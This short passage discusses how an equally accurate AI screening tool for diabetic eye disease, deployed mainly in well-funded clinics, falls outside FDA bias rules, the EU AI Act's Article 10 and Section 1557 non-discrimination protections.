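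None of the health rules clearly covers the AI tool for diabetic eye disease that works equally well for everyone but reaches mainly well-funded clinics. The tool makes no systematic errors, so it is not biased under the FDA's definition, and its data may have no flaws that would fall under Article 10. Section 1557 does not protect people on the basis of income or insurance, so uninsured patients would have to show that they were disadvantaged because of race, disability or another listed characteristic.
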